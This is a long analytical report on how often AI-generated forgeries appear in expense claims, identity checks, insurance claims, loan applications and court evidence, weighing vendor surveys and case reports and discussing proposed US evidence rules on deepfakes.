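Emburse, which sells expense software, reported in *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) that 34% of 2,000 professionals admitted using AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense. The figure was 40% in the US and 29% in the UK. A research agency surveyed 1,000 people in each country online over four days in May 2026.

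Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) divides the American answers by purpose: 19% had invented a purchase, 15% had inflated a real one, and 6% had replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. PYMNTS treats these as shares of the people who admitted using AI, but they add up to 40%, so they must be shares of all American respondents. About one in seven of those who admitted it (6 out of 40) was replacing a lost receipt for a genuine purchase.

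An employee who recreates a lost receipt has made a false document, but the employer may well owe the money. AppZen's count presumably includes some of these receipts, since a fake receipt for a real lunch can look the same as one for an invented lunch. AppZen may also have flagged some claims before anyone paid them, so the $148,143 is the total amount claimed, not the amount lost.

Emburse's accounts of the survey differ on what people admitted. The American press release describes the 19% as people who completely fabricated a purchase, whereas the other article describes 19% as people who got back more than they had spent. Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate* reports that 29% had used AI to "generate or manipulate" receipts. Someone who had used an app to sharpen a blurred photo of a genuine receipt might answer yes to that. None of the three accounts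 includes the survey question.

Emburse's margin of error of 3 percentage points covers only random sampling error. People who answer online surveys may also differ from other workers, and some click through without reading. Careless answers distort the results most when a behaviour is rare. If 2% of workers had made a fake receipt and a tenth of respondents chose yes or no at random, the survey would report nearly 7%. Carelessness alone could not produce 34%, though, because about two-thirds of respondents would have to answer at random.

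Emburse also reports that 9% of respondents had built their own AI tools to generate fake receipts. That seems very high for a sample of ordinary professionals, even if some counted a customised chatbot as a tool.

Earlier rates of admitted fraud varied widely depending on who was asked. *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, cites a 2024 survey in which 24% of employees admitted expense fraud, and reports that 42% of UK public sector decision makers admitted submitting fraudulent claims. AI may have tempted people into fraud who would never have used Photoshop, but Emburse's survey cannot show this because its 34% falls between the earlier figures.

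In a survey described in Accounting Today's *Fraudulent filings*, one in ten respondents knew that people in their organisation were falsifying expenses with AI, while 67% of finance chiefs thought it likely. Business Age's *AI is changing the face of expense fraud* attributes the survey to SAP Concur, another seller of expense software. The 67% figure measures how worried finance chiefs are, and news coverage may have contributed to that worry.

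### A third of workers, but few receipts

Emburse's 34% and Verma's "extremely small percentage" can both be true because Emburse counted people and Verma was talking about receipts. If 1,000 employees each submit 60 receipts a year, and 340 of them submit one AI-made receipt, the fakes are 340 of 60,000 receipts, or about 0.6%. Emburse also asked whether people had generated a receipt, and some who had may never have submitted it.

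The numbers of people are harder to reconcile. Thrift reports that AppZen caught 142 employees across 22 countries at the Fortune 10 company. Even if only 10,000 of the company's staff claim expenses, which is probably too few, a 34% rate would mean that 3,400 of them had submitted an AI-made receipt and that AppZen had caught about 4% of those. Either AppZen misses nearly all of these people or the survey greatly overstates how many there are. Both are probably true to some extent, but the 34% is the weaker figure because descriptions of the survey vary.

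Some support for the general trend comes from outside the expense-software business. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* reports that fraud investigators are finding receipts and other documents that employees made with AI, though it gives no count.

### Sumsub's 2%

AI accounts for a much smaller share of fake identity documents, according to the best available figure. Sumsub, which sells identity checks to banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, reports in *AI Fake IDs and the New KYC Risk* (2026) that 2% of the fake documents it detected over six months of 2025 were made with generative tools such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

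It is unclear which fakes Sumsub counts as AI-made. The same article describes OnlyFake as a generative AI service, although its founder says that AI supplied only the faces and backgrounds. If Sumsub counts a template forgery with an AI-generated portrait as AI-made, fully synthetic IDs must make up less than 2% of the fakes. If it counts only pictures that came straight from a chatbot, more than 2% of the fakes may contain some AI-generated material.

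### Entrust's falling fraud rate

Entrust, a competitor of Sumsub, publishes a longer series of fraud rates but no figure for AI-made documents. Its *2027 Identity Fraud Report*, published in November 2026, says the share of checks that turned up document fraud fell from 3.1% to 2.5% in a year. The 2.5% rate was the lowest in the report's eight years and 44% below the rate two years earlier.

Entrust also classifies the fakes by type. A physical counterfeit is a manufactured false card, and a digital forgery is an altered image of a genuine document. Multiplying each type's share by the overall fraud rate estimates how often that type appeared. The 2026 figures cover September 2025 to August 2026, and the overall rate for 2024 is calculated from the 44% fall.

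| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document fraud, share of checks | About 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Physical counterfeits, share of fakes | 32.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Digital forgeries, share of fakes | 57.5% | 34.8% | 28.4% |
| Physical counterfeits per 1,000 checks | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Digital forgeries per 1,000 checks | 26 | 11 | 7 |

On these estimates, physical counterfeits barely became more common, and their share grew because digital forgeries fell by almost three-quarters. That fall came over the same two years in which image models became able to produce legible text. Entrust, however, presents the growing share of physical counterfeits as a sign that organised printing operations are thriving.

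Earlier reports had suggested the opposite. Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes* reported a 244% rise in digital forgeries in 2024. A year later, Infosecurity Magazine's *GenAI and Deepfakes Drive Digital Forgeries and Biometric Fraud* reported that Entrust attributed the digital forgeries to easy-to-use editing tools and generative AI. Those tools have only improved since then, so they cannot be the main factor in how many digital forgeries Entrust detects.

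The fall does not prove that forgers have given up on AI. Some AI-made forgeries may now go undetected, and others may be in the wrong category, because a generated picture of a licence lying on a carpet looks like a photograph of a physical card. Forgers may also have moved to other methods. Entrust reports that injection attacks, which bypass the camera, grew by 224% in 2026, but many of them used genuine pictures of real people and documents, so they are not a count of AI forgeries either.

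In a press release, Entrust (2026) announced that sophisticated document fraud had "surged 20x". The figure refers to forgeries that Entrust graded as medium in sophistication, which rose from about 2% of fakes to 39% in one year. Forgers may have improved that quickly, but the line between an easy forgery and a medium one is a matter of judgement, and a small change in where Entrust draws it could reclassify many cases. A well-printed plastic card made without AI can also be graded medium.

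### Official figures

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, has confirmed that criminals used generative AI to alter or create pictures of IDs and opened some accounts with them. Sumsub cites FinCEN's alert as evidence of the danger. The alert is good evidence that such accounts exist, but it gives no number for them.

Official fraud totals are too broad to measure the number of AI-made documents. Apetrei (2026), in *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*, gives the US Federal Trade Commission's figure of $15.9 billion in reported losses for 2025, 27% more than in 2024. That total covers many kinds of fraud, most of which need no forged document. A public body counting AI-made documents would depend on reports from banks and other victims. A bank may know that an ID was false without knowing how someone made it, and in most of the criminal cases,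 investigators learned how the document was made only because the suspect told them.

### Why 2% and 70.8% can both be right

Sumsub's 2% and AppZen's 70.8% differ partly because they cover different dates. Sumsub's figure is for six months of 2025, and AppZen's share was still about 14% in September of that year, which leaves a much smaller difference to explain.

An ordinary chatbot can make a usable fake receipt, but template sellers charge less than $10 for a fake licence that is more accurate than a chatbot's.

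The people committing the fraud differ too. AppZen catches employees filing expense claims, few of whom would use a criminal website to fake a receipt for a $32 lunch. Many of the people Sumsub catches are probably professionals who already have a supplier of forged documents. The type of forgery also varies by region. In Entrust's figures, digital forgeries were 47.2% of document fraud in the Asia-Pacific region and 13.4% in the Americas. A company that won many new customers in Asia could therefore report a large worldwide rise in digital forgery even if the rate had not changed in any country.

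The companies may also recognise AI in different ways. An employee often uploads a receipt as a file, which may still contain metadata naming the program that made it. AppZen lists metadata analysis among its methods in *AI-generated fake receipts*. That evidence is lost if the employee takes a screenshot, as Thrift points out, or if an ID check makes the applicant photograph a printed card. The checking company then has only the picture to judge by, and may record the document as a fake without identifying it as AI-made.

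A high percentage can also represent fewer documents than a low one if it is taken from a smaller total. If Sumsub detected about 74,000 fakes in its six months, 2% of them would equal AppZen's count for a full year.

### What the companies cannot count

No company can count the forgeries it accepts as genuine. This affects the percentages as well as the totals, because detectors may find one kind of fake more easily than another. Suppose employees submit 500 AI-made receipts and 500 template forgeries, and the software catches 30% of the first kind and 90% of the second. It will flag 150 AI-made receipts and 450 template forgeries, so AI will seem to account for 25% of the fakes. If an update raises the catch rate for AI-made receipts to 90%, the reported share will double to 50% even if employees submit the same receipts.

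These counts might miss many fake receipts. According to AppZen's webinar page, the top four fake-receipt websites produced more than 3.5 million receipts in six months, over 2,000 times as many as the AI-made receipts AppZen caught in a year. But people can also use these sites for jokes or to replace lost receipts, most users presumably work for companies that are not AppZen customers, and the sites may use templates instead of AI.

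Some of the flagged receipts may be genuine. If AppZen's software examined 10 million receipts in a year and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, a large number compared with the 1,471 flagged. Neither CTMfile nor PYMNTS reports how many of the 1,471 the employers confirmed as fake, for example by checking with the restaurant or getting an admission from the employee.

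Growth rates are even less informative without the starting number. Entrust reports that deepfakes, meaning AI-made faces and videos, increased by 2,200% in the Americas. That could be an increase from 10 cases to 230 or from 10,000 to 230,000. AppZen's count started from zero, so its growth can't be expressed as a percentage, and even a modest number of cases would have looked like a sharp rise.

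Fraud rates from different companies are not comparable. Entrust puts the fraud rate at cryptocurrency companies at 5.8%, while the *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from Shufti, another seller of identity checks, finds identity fraud in 22.49% of crypto verifications in the first half of 2026. The two companies have different customers and may count different things as fraud. Outside auditors usually don't check the companies' calculations, either. Entrust reports "a 32.3% jump in two years" in physical counterfeits, but 32.3% was their share of fakes in 2024. That share rose to 61.1%, an increase of 28.8 percentage points, or 89%.

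All of these companies sell products to combat the fraud they measure. Emburse's revenue chief says in the press release that "the only effective defense is AI-powered prevention and detection", which Emburse supplies. Admissions that make the problem look smaller deserve more trust, such as Verma's remark that fakes are a tiny share of receipts. Entrust's falling fraud rate is a less clear case, because Entrust can also present the fall as proof that its product works.

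## Reports from insurers, lenders and other recipients of documents

UK insurers detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. The figures come from the Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body. Several insurers say they are seeing claims supported by AI-made evidence, but neither the ABI's figures nor the insurers' headline totals count these claims separately.

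### Where forged documents enter a claim

Suppose a driver reports that another car has hit theirs. The insurer can confirm from its own records that the policy covers the car, but it relies on the driver for photographs of the damage, a garage's repair estimate and perhaps a police report. After the repair, the garage's invoice supports the payment. The driver may also send a hire bill for a replacement car, or medical records and treatment bills for an injury. A forger could fake any of these documents, or several that agree with one another.

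Other insurance claims depend on different documents. After a burglary, a claimant has to use a receipt or valuation to show that they owned a stolen watch and what it was worth. A travel insurer may receive a bill from a hospital abroad, and a life insurer receives a death certificate.

A life insurer can ask the registry whether it issued a death certificate, and the payout is usually large enough to justify checking. A garage invoice has no security features, and a motor insurer may never have dealt with the garage.

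Small claims are the most exposed to forged images because inspecting them costs too much. Suppose an inspection costs £150 and 2% of claims are fake. Inspecting 100 claims of £300 each would cost £15,000 and save at most £600. On these assumptions, an inspection pays for itself only when the claim is above £7,500, so an insurer has a good reason to settle smaller claims from uploaded pictures.

Customers like fast payment, and insurers have built phone apps to provide it. Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025), writing for the consultancy Milliman, think motor insurers are particularly exposed to fraud because these apps make it easy to submit false accident photographs and police reports.

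Someone who gets one small claim past an insurer can try again. City of London Police arrested a woman on suspicion of fraud over 37 claims for missed or delayed transport.

### Cases that insurers and police describe

The clearest case of a photograph and a document supporting each other comes from Allianz. In *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*, Rosanes reports that someone copied a picture of a van from its owner's company page on social media, added an AI-generated crack to the bumper, and claimed £1,000 for repairs that never happened. Allianz says criminals back up such pictures with fabricated repair invoices. The photograph makes the invoice more believable and the invoice puts a price on the damage, but neither is independent evidence if the same person made both.

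Rosanes gives no date for the van case and does not explain how Allianz knew that the crack came from an image model. The original photograph would prove that someone had altered the picture, but a skilled person could have added the crack in Photoshop.

A customer of Admiral, another UK insurer, tried to claim twice for one damaged car by showing it with a different number plate in the second picture. Insurance News' *‘Amateurish’ AI images a feature of exaggerated claims* lists this among Admiral's recent cases, along with a claim that used photographs of damaged luggage from the internet. Rosanes describes the luggage pictures as AI fabrications, but if they came from the internet, the claimant may not have needed AI.

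Many forged documents in insurance claims have no known connection with image models. Zurich caught a student who claimed for frozen food spoiled in a power cut. The Independent reports that the receipt had been digitally altered, but the reward points had not been increased to match. Another Zurich customer changed the date on a receipt for lost baggage after using the same receipt in an earlier claim.

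In an older Australian case, a man claimed the full A$100,000 of his cover for stolen goods and submitted eight invoices. His insurer, QBE, established that he had made them with "an online tool". Insurance News reports that the files' metadata showed he had created all eight on two occasions, well after the dates printed on them. He said they were duplicate copies.

Forged medical documents have led to at least one recent conviction. City of London Police report that a defendant pleaded guilty to fraud over a travel insurance claim supported by fabricated records of treatment in the Caribbean. In the same operation, officers arrested a man who had allegedly faked his own drowning in Nigeria.

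| Case | False evidence | Was AI used? |
|---|---|---|
| Van repair, Allianz | Photograph with an added crack | Reported, but without the evidence for it |
| Car claimed for twice, Admiral | Photograph with a changed number plate | Assumed |
| Spoiled food and lost baggage, Zurich | Altered receipts | Not established |
| Stolen goods, QBE | Eight invoices | Not established |
| Treatment in the Caribbean | Medical documents | Not established |

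### What the insurers' totals include

The large totals in news reports cover fraud of every kind.

| Source and period | Detected fraud | Cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABI, all members, 2025 | £1.34 billion | 93,900 | £14,300 |
| Aviva, 2025 | £233 million | More than 18,400 | About £12,700 |
| Allianz UK, 2025 | £174 million | More than 34,200 | About £5,100 |
| Zurich UK, year to September 2026 | £109.3 million | 4,359 | About £25,100 |
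| Admiral, 2025 | £86.8 million | Not given | Not given |

These rows are hard to compare. Allianz alone reports more than a third as many cases as the ABI counts for the whole industry, probably because Allianz includes false policies and applications as well as false claims.

Aviva's record fraud total of £233 million is the one people most often connect with AI. Insurance Times reports that the company saw "a growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance, and describes a move from staged collisions towards inflated bills for repairs, hire cars and injuries. OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written summary, attributes more than £230 million in fraudulent claims, almost the entire total, to criminals' use of AI tools, but Aviva did not make that claim. The total includes the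 Direct Line brands for the first time, so it is not directly comparable with the previous year's, as eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) points out.

The insurer Admiral detected 71% more fraud by value in 2025 than in 2024, which it attributes to people exaggerating their claims and to its own better detection. It says it regularly receives manipulated images and fabricated documents, but that many of the images are amateurish. Amateurish fakes are the easiest to detect, so this remark is weak evidence about the quality of the fakes in claims Admiral paid.

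The other two insurers give AI less prominence. Allianz UK (2026) lists its main trends as staged and contrived accidents, injury claims that grow after the insurer has accepted them, and "ghost brokers" who sell false policies. It does not list AI-made evidence, although Allianz staff warned about it elsewhere. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports that Zurich's UK fraud chief named AI-generated evidence as one of four tactics when the company announced its results. More than half of Zurich's total was casualty fraud, meaning false claims over injuries and other liabilities.

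Unlike the insurers' accounts, surveys give percentages for AI, but they mostly measure opinion. In a 2024 survey by Sprout.ai, which sells claims automation, 19% of UK claims handlers believed that one claim in four came with fake documents made or altered with "AI or digital tools", according to Claims Journal's *Survey* (2024). The survey predates image models that could reliably write legible text, and its wording also covers ordinary editing software. Verisk, which sells data and fraud tools to insurers, found that 98% of insurers agreed that AI editing tools were fuelling a rise in "digital media fraud". This shows that insurers are worried but does not measure how many false claims they receive.

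When Verisk surveyed consumers, 55% of Generation Z and 49% of millennials said they were at least somewhat likely to make a small, rule-bending edit to a claim photograph or document, compared with 12% of baby boomers. These people were describing what they might do, and some may have had a harmless edit in mind. Still, if even a tenth of them made such an edit, insurers would receive many altered pictures from people with no connection to organised crime.

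Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reports that Australian insurers believe their defences have fallen behind. Wu and colleagues, whose review covers incidents up to October 2026, conclude that public reporting cannot measure how often people misuse the current image models.

### What AI adds to exaggeration and hand editing

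Most insurance fraud does not depend on a convincing forgery. Exaggerated loss was the most common kind in the ABI's 2025 figures, with 26,900 cases, or 29% of the total. Insurance News' *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb* puts its value in 2024 at £466 million, about 40% of the fraud reported for that year in the ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion*. An image model would have been little help in the following two cases. One Allianz claimant had an £8,000 claim accepted and then added injuries that took it to £56,000. A cyclist claimed £10 million for injuries that supposedly required round-the-clock care, until surveillance showed the cyclist regularly leaving home without apparent symptoms.

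AI matters more when the insurer asks for proof. Suppose a customer's laptop is stolen, and the customer claims £1,200 for it after paying £700. A request for the receipt once made most people back down, because few could edit one well. Now the customer can use AI to make a receipt for £1,200 within minutes. Even if this happens often, insurers will record it as exaggeration, and the ABI's figures will not show that AI was involved.

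Between 2024 and 2025, the number of false claims detected by insurers fell by 2.7% across the industry, while their total value rose. In property insurance, detected cases fell by 6.2% and their average value rose to a record £11,400. These changes are some indirect evidence that easier forgery is not producing large numbers of small false claims. If it were, insurers should have detected more cases, with a lower average value.

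Travel insurance does fit the pattern. Detected cases rose by 85% to 4,500, while their value rose by only 16% to £8.6 million, so the average case fell from about £3,000 to about £1,900. Travel claims often depend on bills, receipts and letters from businesses abroad that an insurer cannot easily question, so one would expect easy forgery to show up there first. But better detection of small claims would produce the same figures, and so would a few people who each submitted dozens of claims. Travel also made up only 0.6% of the value of all detected fraud, so doubling it would barely change the industry total.

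Zurich's *Insurance must prepare for a rise in deepfake AI fraud* uses "shallowfakes" for edits made with ordinary software and "deepfakes" for AI-generated fakes, and reports that the company was seeing more and more shallowfakes. Deepfakes may avoid some of the old mistakes. Zurich's baggage claimant submitted the same receipt twice, which a customer who generates a new receipt for every claim would not do.

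Other evidence can expose a forgery however good the picture is. The van's owner could have told Allianz that the bumper was intact. The shop that supposedly sold the frozen food has its own sales records. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4834764*, a UK dispute over repair invoices, the ombudsman did not believe that one sum was an interim payment, because it matched the full amount of the original invoice.

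The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports a significant increase in sophisticated false invoices and estimates, and in emails that create a false chain of correspondence. Such emails can make a false invoice harder to expose, because an insurer that compares the two may find that they agree. The firm also sees more letters to insurers that appear to be AI-generated because their language is generic. Generic language is weak evidence of fraud, since many honest people now use chatbots to help them write to their insurers.

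A claimant who submits a forged document can lose the valid part of a claim as well as the exaggerated part. The Australian ombudsman accepted that the man with eight invoices had suffered some genuine loss that his policy covered, but still allowed QBE to refuse the whole claim. Someone who uses AI to replace a lost receipt for a real purchase takes a similar risk.

An insurer's suspicion can also harm honest customers. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5672565*, an insurer found inconsistencies in a customer's accommodation invoices and asked for an explanation. The customer did not address its concerns. Based on both the invoices and that silence, the ombudsman allowed the insurer to apply its fraud clause and seek to recover what it had paid. An insurer whose software flags more documents will send more of these queries, including some to honest people who are ill, abroad or bad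 at paperwork.

### False policies sold to drivers

Insurance customers receive forged documents too. In ghost broking, a fraudster sells a driver a policy that is invalid or does not exist, and the driver may not find out until after a crash. Rosanes reports that fraudsters are now generating entirely fictitious policy documents. The Insurance Fraud Bureau, a UK industry body, recorded a 52% rise in ghost broking between 2022 and 2024.

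That rise came before ChatGPT could generate a convincing image of a page of text, so image models are unlikely to have caused much of it. A false policy is also easy to make without them, because the buyer has often never seen a real one. Rosanes cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which 49% of young drivers had bought insurance through social media or messaging platforms, and four in ten were not confident they could identify a fake policy. A slightly better image probably makes little difference to these buyers.

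### Payslips, bank statements and loans

To check whether an applicant earns enough to repay the loan, a mortgage lender may ask for payslips, bank statements and a letter from the employer. Someone who earns too little has a strong incentive to alter them.

In August 2026, Richard Atkinson, head of fraud and identity at Experian in Australia and New Zealand, said AI-generated income documents had become so good that identifying them was "nearing on impossible". *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reported the interview, but its headline omits that Atkinson was talking about manual review. Experian sells the data and automated checks that lenders would buy if they stopped trusting their staff to spot fakes.

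The experiments with reviewers give good support to Atkinson's remark as a claim about judging documents by eye. But the loan processors in the underwriter study caught some forgeries by comparing numbers, so a reviewer who compares numbers thoroughly has a better chance of catching a forgery than one who studies fonts.

Changing an income consistently takes some work. Suppose an applicant takes home $5,000 a month and alters a payslip to show $7,000. The tax and running totals on the payslip must also change. The bank statement must show deposits of $7,000, and after three paydays its balance must be $6,000 higher. Software can keep these figures in agreement, so comparing them catches careless forgers more reliably than competent ones. The lender can still confirm the income with the employer or get the transactions directly from the applicant's bank.

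Atkinson's evidence about the cause is weaker. Experian saw "a really tight correlation" between better forgeries and the release of Nano Banana Pro the previous November. That correlation can suggest a cause, but it cannot identify the tool used to make a particular payslip. Experian must also have recognised these documents as false somehow, so at least one method could detect them.

The day before the interview appeared, AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crimes agency, announced the results of Operation Claw, which analysed data from ten major banks and found suspected mortgage fraud that may amount to hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on properties in Sydney. Tchetchenian mentions the project alongside Atkinson's warning, but this does not show that AI made the documents behind those loans. AUSTRAC referred mortgage brokers, accountants and lawyers to the authorities. If professionals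 helped to arrange the loans, some could have prepared false papers without an image model. The project is better evidence that analysing data from many banks together can reveal suspicious loans that individual banks approved.

The case of the Indian brothers accused of borrowing with AI-edited IDs is closer to Atkinson's concern, though their loans were small. Atkinson says Experian sees the greatest exposure in mortgages and vehicle finance. Mortgage applications go through more checks, but a large loan makes a careful forgery worth the effort.

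Landlords and letting agents ask for many of the same documents but have fewer ways to check them. A private landlord with one flat has no fraud department and cannot compare an applicant with thousands of others. Calling the employer would expose many forged employment letters if the landlord finds the number independently, since the number on a forged letter may belong to a friend of the forger.

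### Sick notes, diplomas, references and refunds

Employers face a similar choice between accepting a picture of a document and asking whoever issued the original. The medical association that received the Austrian engineer's forged diploma had time to check with the university and a strong reason to do so, since a false doctor could injure patients. A shop hiring for the weekend may only glance at a school certificate, but a forged one would also do much less harm.

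A reference letter is easier to forge than a diploma because it has no standard layout. Its value depends almost entirely on who wrote it, so an employer learns more by speaking to the referee than by examining the letter. Sick notes are harder to check. An employer can ask a surgery whether it issued a note, but the doctor usually cannot discuss the patient. Few managers would make even that call over two days' absence, so most such notes, like a $32 lunch receipt, would go unchecked.

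A customer making a false refund claim does not need to forge a document if the shop already has a record of the order. For example, a customer who wants money back for a broken blender may send the shop a receipt and a photograph of the damage. A false receipt should fail because it can be checked against the shop's record, but the shop has no record of what happened to the blender after delivery, so the customer has more to gain from altering the photograph. An insurer has neither record, so a claimant may have reason to forge both.

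## Forged documents in courts and the rules of evidence

A document offered in court usually faces an opponent with a reason to challenge it, while an insurer or employer who receives the same document has to question it without that help. Courts admit documents on fairly little proof of authenticity and rely on the opposing party to expose forgeries. A convincing fake is therefore most dangerous when that party can't afford to investigate it.

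### How a document becomes evidence

Suppose a supplier sues a hotel chain in a US federal court over an unpaid bill and offers a signed delivery receipt as evidence. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the supplier must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the receipt is what the supplier says it is. Testimony from a driver who watched the hotel's manager sign it is usually enough.

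The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the receipt genuine. A judge who suspects that the driver is lying should still admit the receipt if a reasonable jury could believe the driver. The hotel can then cross-examine the driver, call the manager and produce its own stock records, and the jury decides whom to believe. In a trial without a jury, the judge makes both decisions.

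In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, calls the standard for authenticating evidence low. On most other questions about admitting evidence, the party offering it must persuade the judge that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. Rule 902 treats some documents, including newspapers and sealed, signed public records, as authentic on their face, so no witness has to vouch for them. This also helps anyone who can forge such a document convincingly.

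### Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield

Ariel and Maridol Mendones represented themselves in a landlord-tenant case in Alameda County, California. They asked for summary judgment, meaning a win without a trial, and submitted videos of a witness speaking to support the request. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes Judge Victoria Kolakowski as saying that the people on screen spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a speaker normally would and seemed "generally robotic". In one video, a woman's mouth movements did not match her words.

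In July 2025 Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), one video's metadata listed the camera as an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Kolakowski noted that Apple's AI features need iOS 18 and a much newer phone. This rules out the phone's built-in AI as an innocent explanation for the odd picture, but does not identify the program that made the video. EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, likens the mismatch to one in an earlier case, *Rossbach*.

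In September, Kolakowski ended the plaintiffs' case with a terminating sanction. Her July order had also raised the possibility of referring them to county prosecutors. *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (Mealey's, 2025) reported in November that the sanction had survived a challenge and covered text messages as well as videos. Kolakowski found these exhibits to be AI-generated "or otherwise altered", so the messages may not have involved AI.

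The messages are more like the documents that banks and landlords receive than the videos are, but they give a judge less to examine because a screenshot of a chat has no voice or lip movements. Checking the other person's phone for the messages would be a better test than examining the screenshot.

### Few challenges on record

Federal judges rarely report disputes over whether evidence is a deepfake. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed trial and bankruptcy judges. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 931 judges replied, a response rate of 45%. Fifteen of them (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most had seen it happen once.

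The survey is weak evidence about forged documents. Its question covered photographs and recordings, so a judge who had dealt with a generated invoice might have answered no. Some of the challenges it counted may have been to genuine evidence, and it missed fakes that nobody noticed. It also left out state courts, which hear most family and housing cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

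One judge's reply described an informant in Texas who gave the government false audiovisual material that was convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later dropped the case without explaining why on the docket, and the deception became public only at the informant's own sentencing for obstructing justice. It is unclear whether the informant used AI. The court never ruled on the material's authenticity, so a search of rulings on deepfakes would have missed the case.

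### Whether the existing rules are enough

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks American evidence rules are mostly adequate. He argues that the rules already let courts deter and detect forgeries, including those made with AI (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

This argument is strongest for documents. Litigants usually expose a forged receipt or letter in court by producing another record. The hotel in the example can show that the manager was abroad on the day of the supposed signature, without having to prove that an image model generated the delivery receipt.

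Grossman and Grimm (2025) predict in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* that judges and juries will struggle to tell real evidence from fake. Mitchell, a law student who reviewed the early disputes, reports growing concern that Rule 901 sets too low a bar for authenticating evidence. Mitchell found very few cases, and their results were "staggeringly inconsistent".

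Two technology companies supported the pessimists when Furman's committee met in Boston in October 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Brinsa points out that both have worked on labelling AI-made media, the main alternative to detecting it. Norder's claim broadly fits the experiments with reviewers, in which people did little better than chance against the strongest models.

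Convincing forgeries matter most when the opposing party has no records to check them against. Suppose a driver is sued over a crash and the injured person claims for 20 sessions of physiotherapy. The driver was not at the clinic and cannot say whether its invoices are real. If the claimant testifies that the clinic issued them, the judge will probably admit them, and the jury will have little reason to doubt invoices that look genuine. The driver's lawyer could demand the clinic's appointment records, but only if the claim is large enough to justify the work.

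### The draft rule held in reserve

Furman's committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for suspected AI fabrications. A party who says that an item is an AI fabrication must first present enough evidence to support that finding. If that party succeeds, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Suppose the hotel shows that the delivery receipt carries a logo the supplier adopted a month after the delivery. A jury could reasonably find the receipt false, but it could also reasonably believe the driver. Under the present rule, the judge would admit the receipt and let the jury decide whether it is genuine. Under the draft, the judge would have to decide that first, and would exclude the receipt if the evidence was evenly balanced.

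The driver's testimony would ordinarily no longer be enough, either. The committee reasons in its explanatory note that a witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is authentic. That is a good point about voice recordings, but with a receipt, the more likely danger is that the witness forged it or knows who did.

The draft also makes the stricter test depend on which tool the forger used. If the supplier had altered the receipt by hand in Photoshop, the lower standard would still apply, although the receipt would be just as false. Investigators often cannot tell which tool a forger used, so parties could argue about software instead of whether the delivery happened. The committee is asking experts whether the rule should cover all AI instead of only generative AI, but the test would still depend on the tool.

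In September 2026 the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, proposed a list of facts that could support the challenger's first step. They include:

- missing or odd metadata, and inconsistent timestamps;
- the absence of the original file when a party offers a copy;
- gaps in the record of who held the file;
- known use of AI tools by the party offering the item;
- independent evidence that contradicts it.

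Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight facts on the full list concern what a person can see or hear in the item. This makes the list useful for documents that look right, but it would also describe a lot of honest evidence. Many people keep only a screenshot of a payment confirmation, with no original file and little metadata. A judge who gave those gaps much weight could require an honest person to prove a payment with more than their own testimony.

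The committee has not approved the draft. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that in 2025 the committee chose not to publish the draft for comment, preferring to have a provision ready in case problems arose. In May 2026 it again decided against an amendment for now, citing the small number of cases and the judges' survey. It put the question to technology experts at the October meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

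Furman wants the draft to be "ready to go without delay" if courts need it. Even a finished draft would take years to become law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707, a different AI proposal that had already been through public comment, was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The public can currently comment on proposed changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902, but not on either AI proposal, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

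### Rule 707 and the verdicts of detectors

Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's judgement that two artworks are similar. An expert who relies on such a program must show that the method is reliable. Rule 707 would impose similar requirements on a party who offers the program's output without an expert. Bellin regards the current lack of such requirements as the real gap in the rules, since no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

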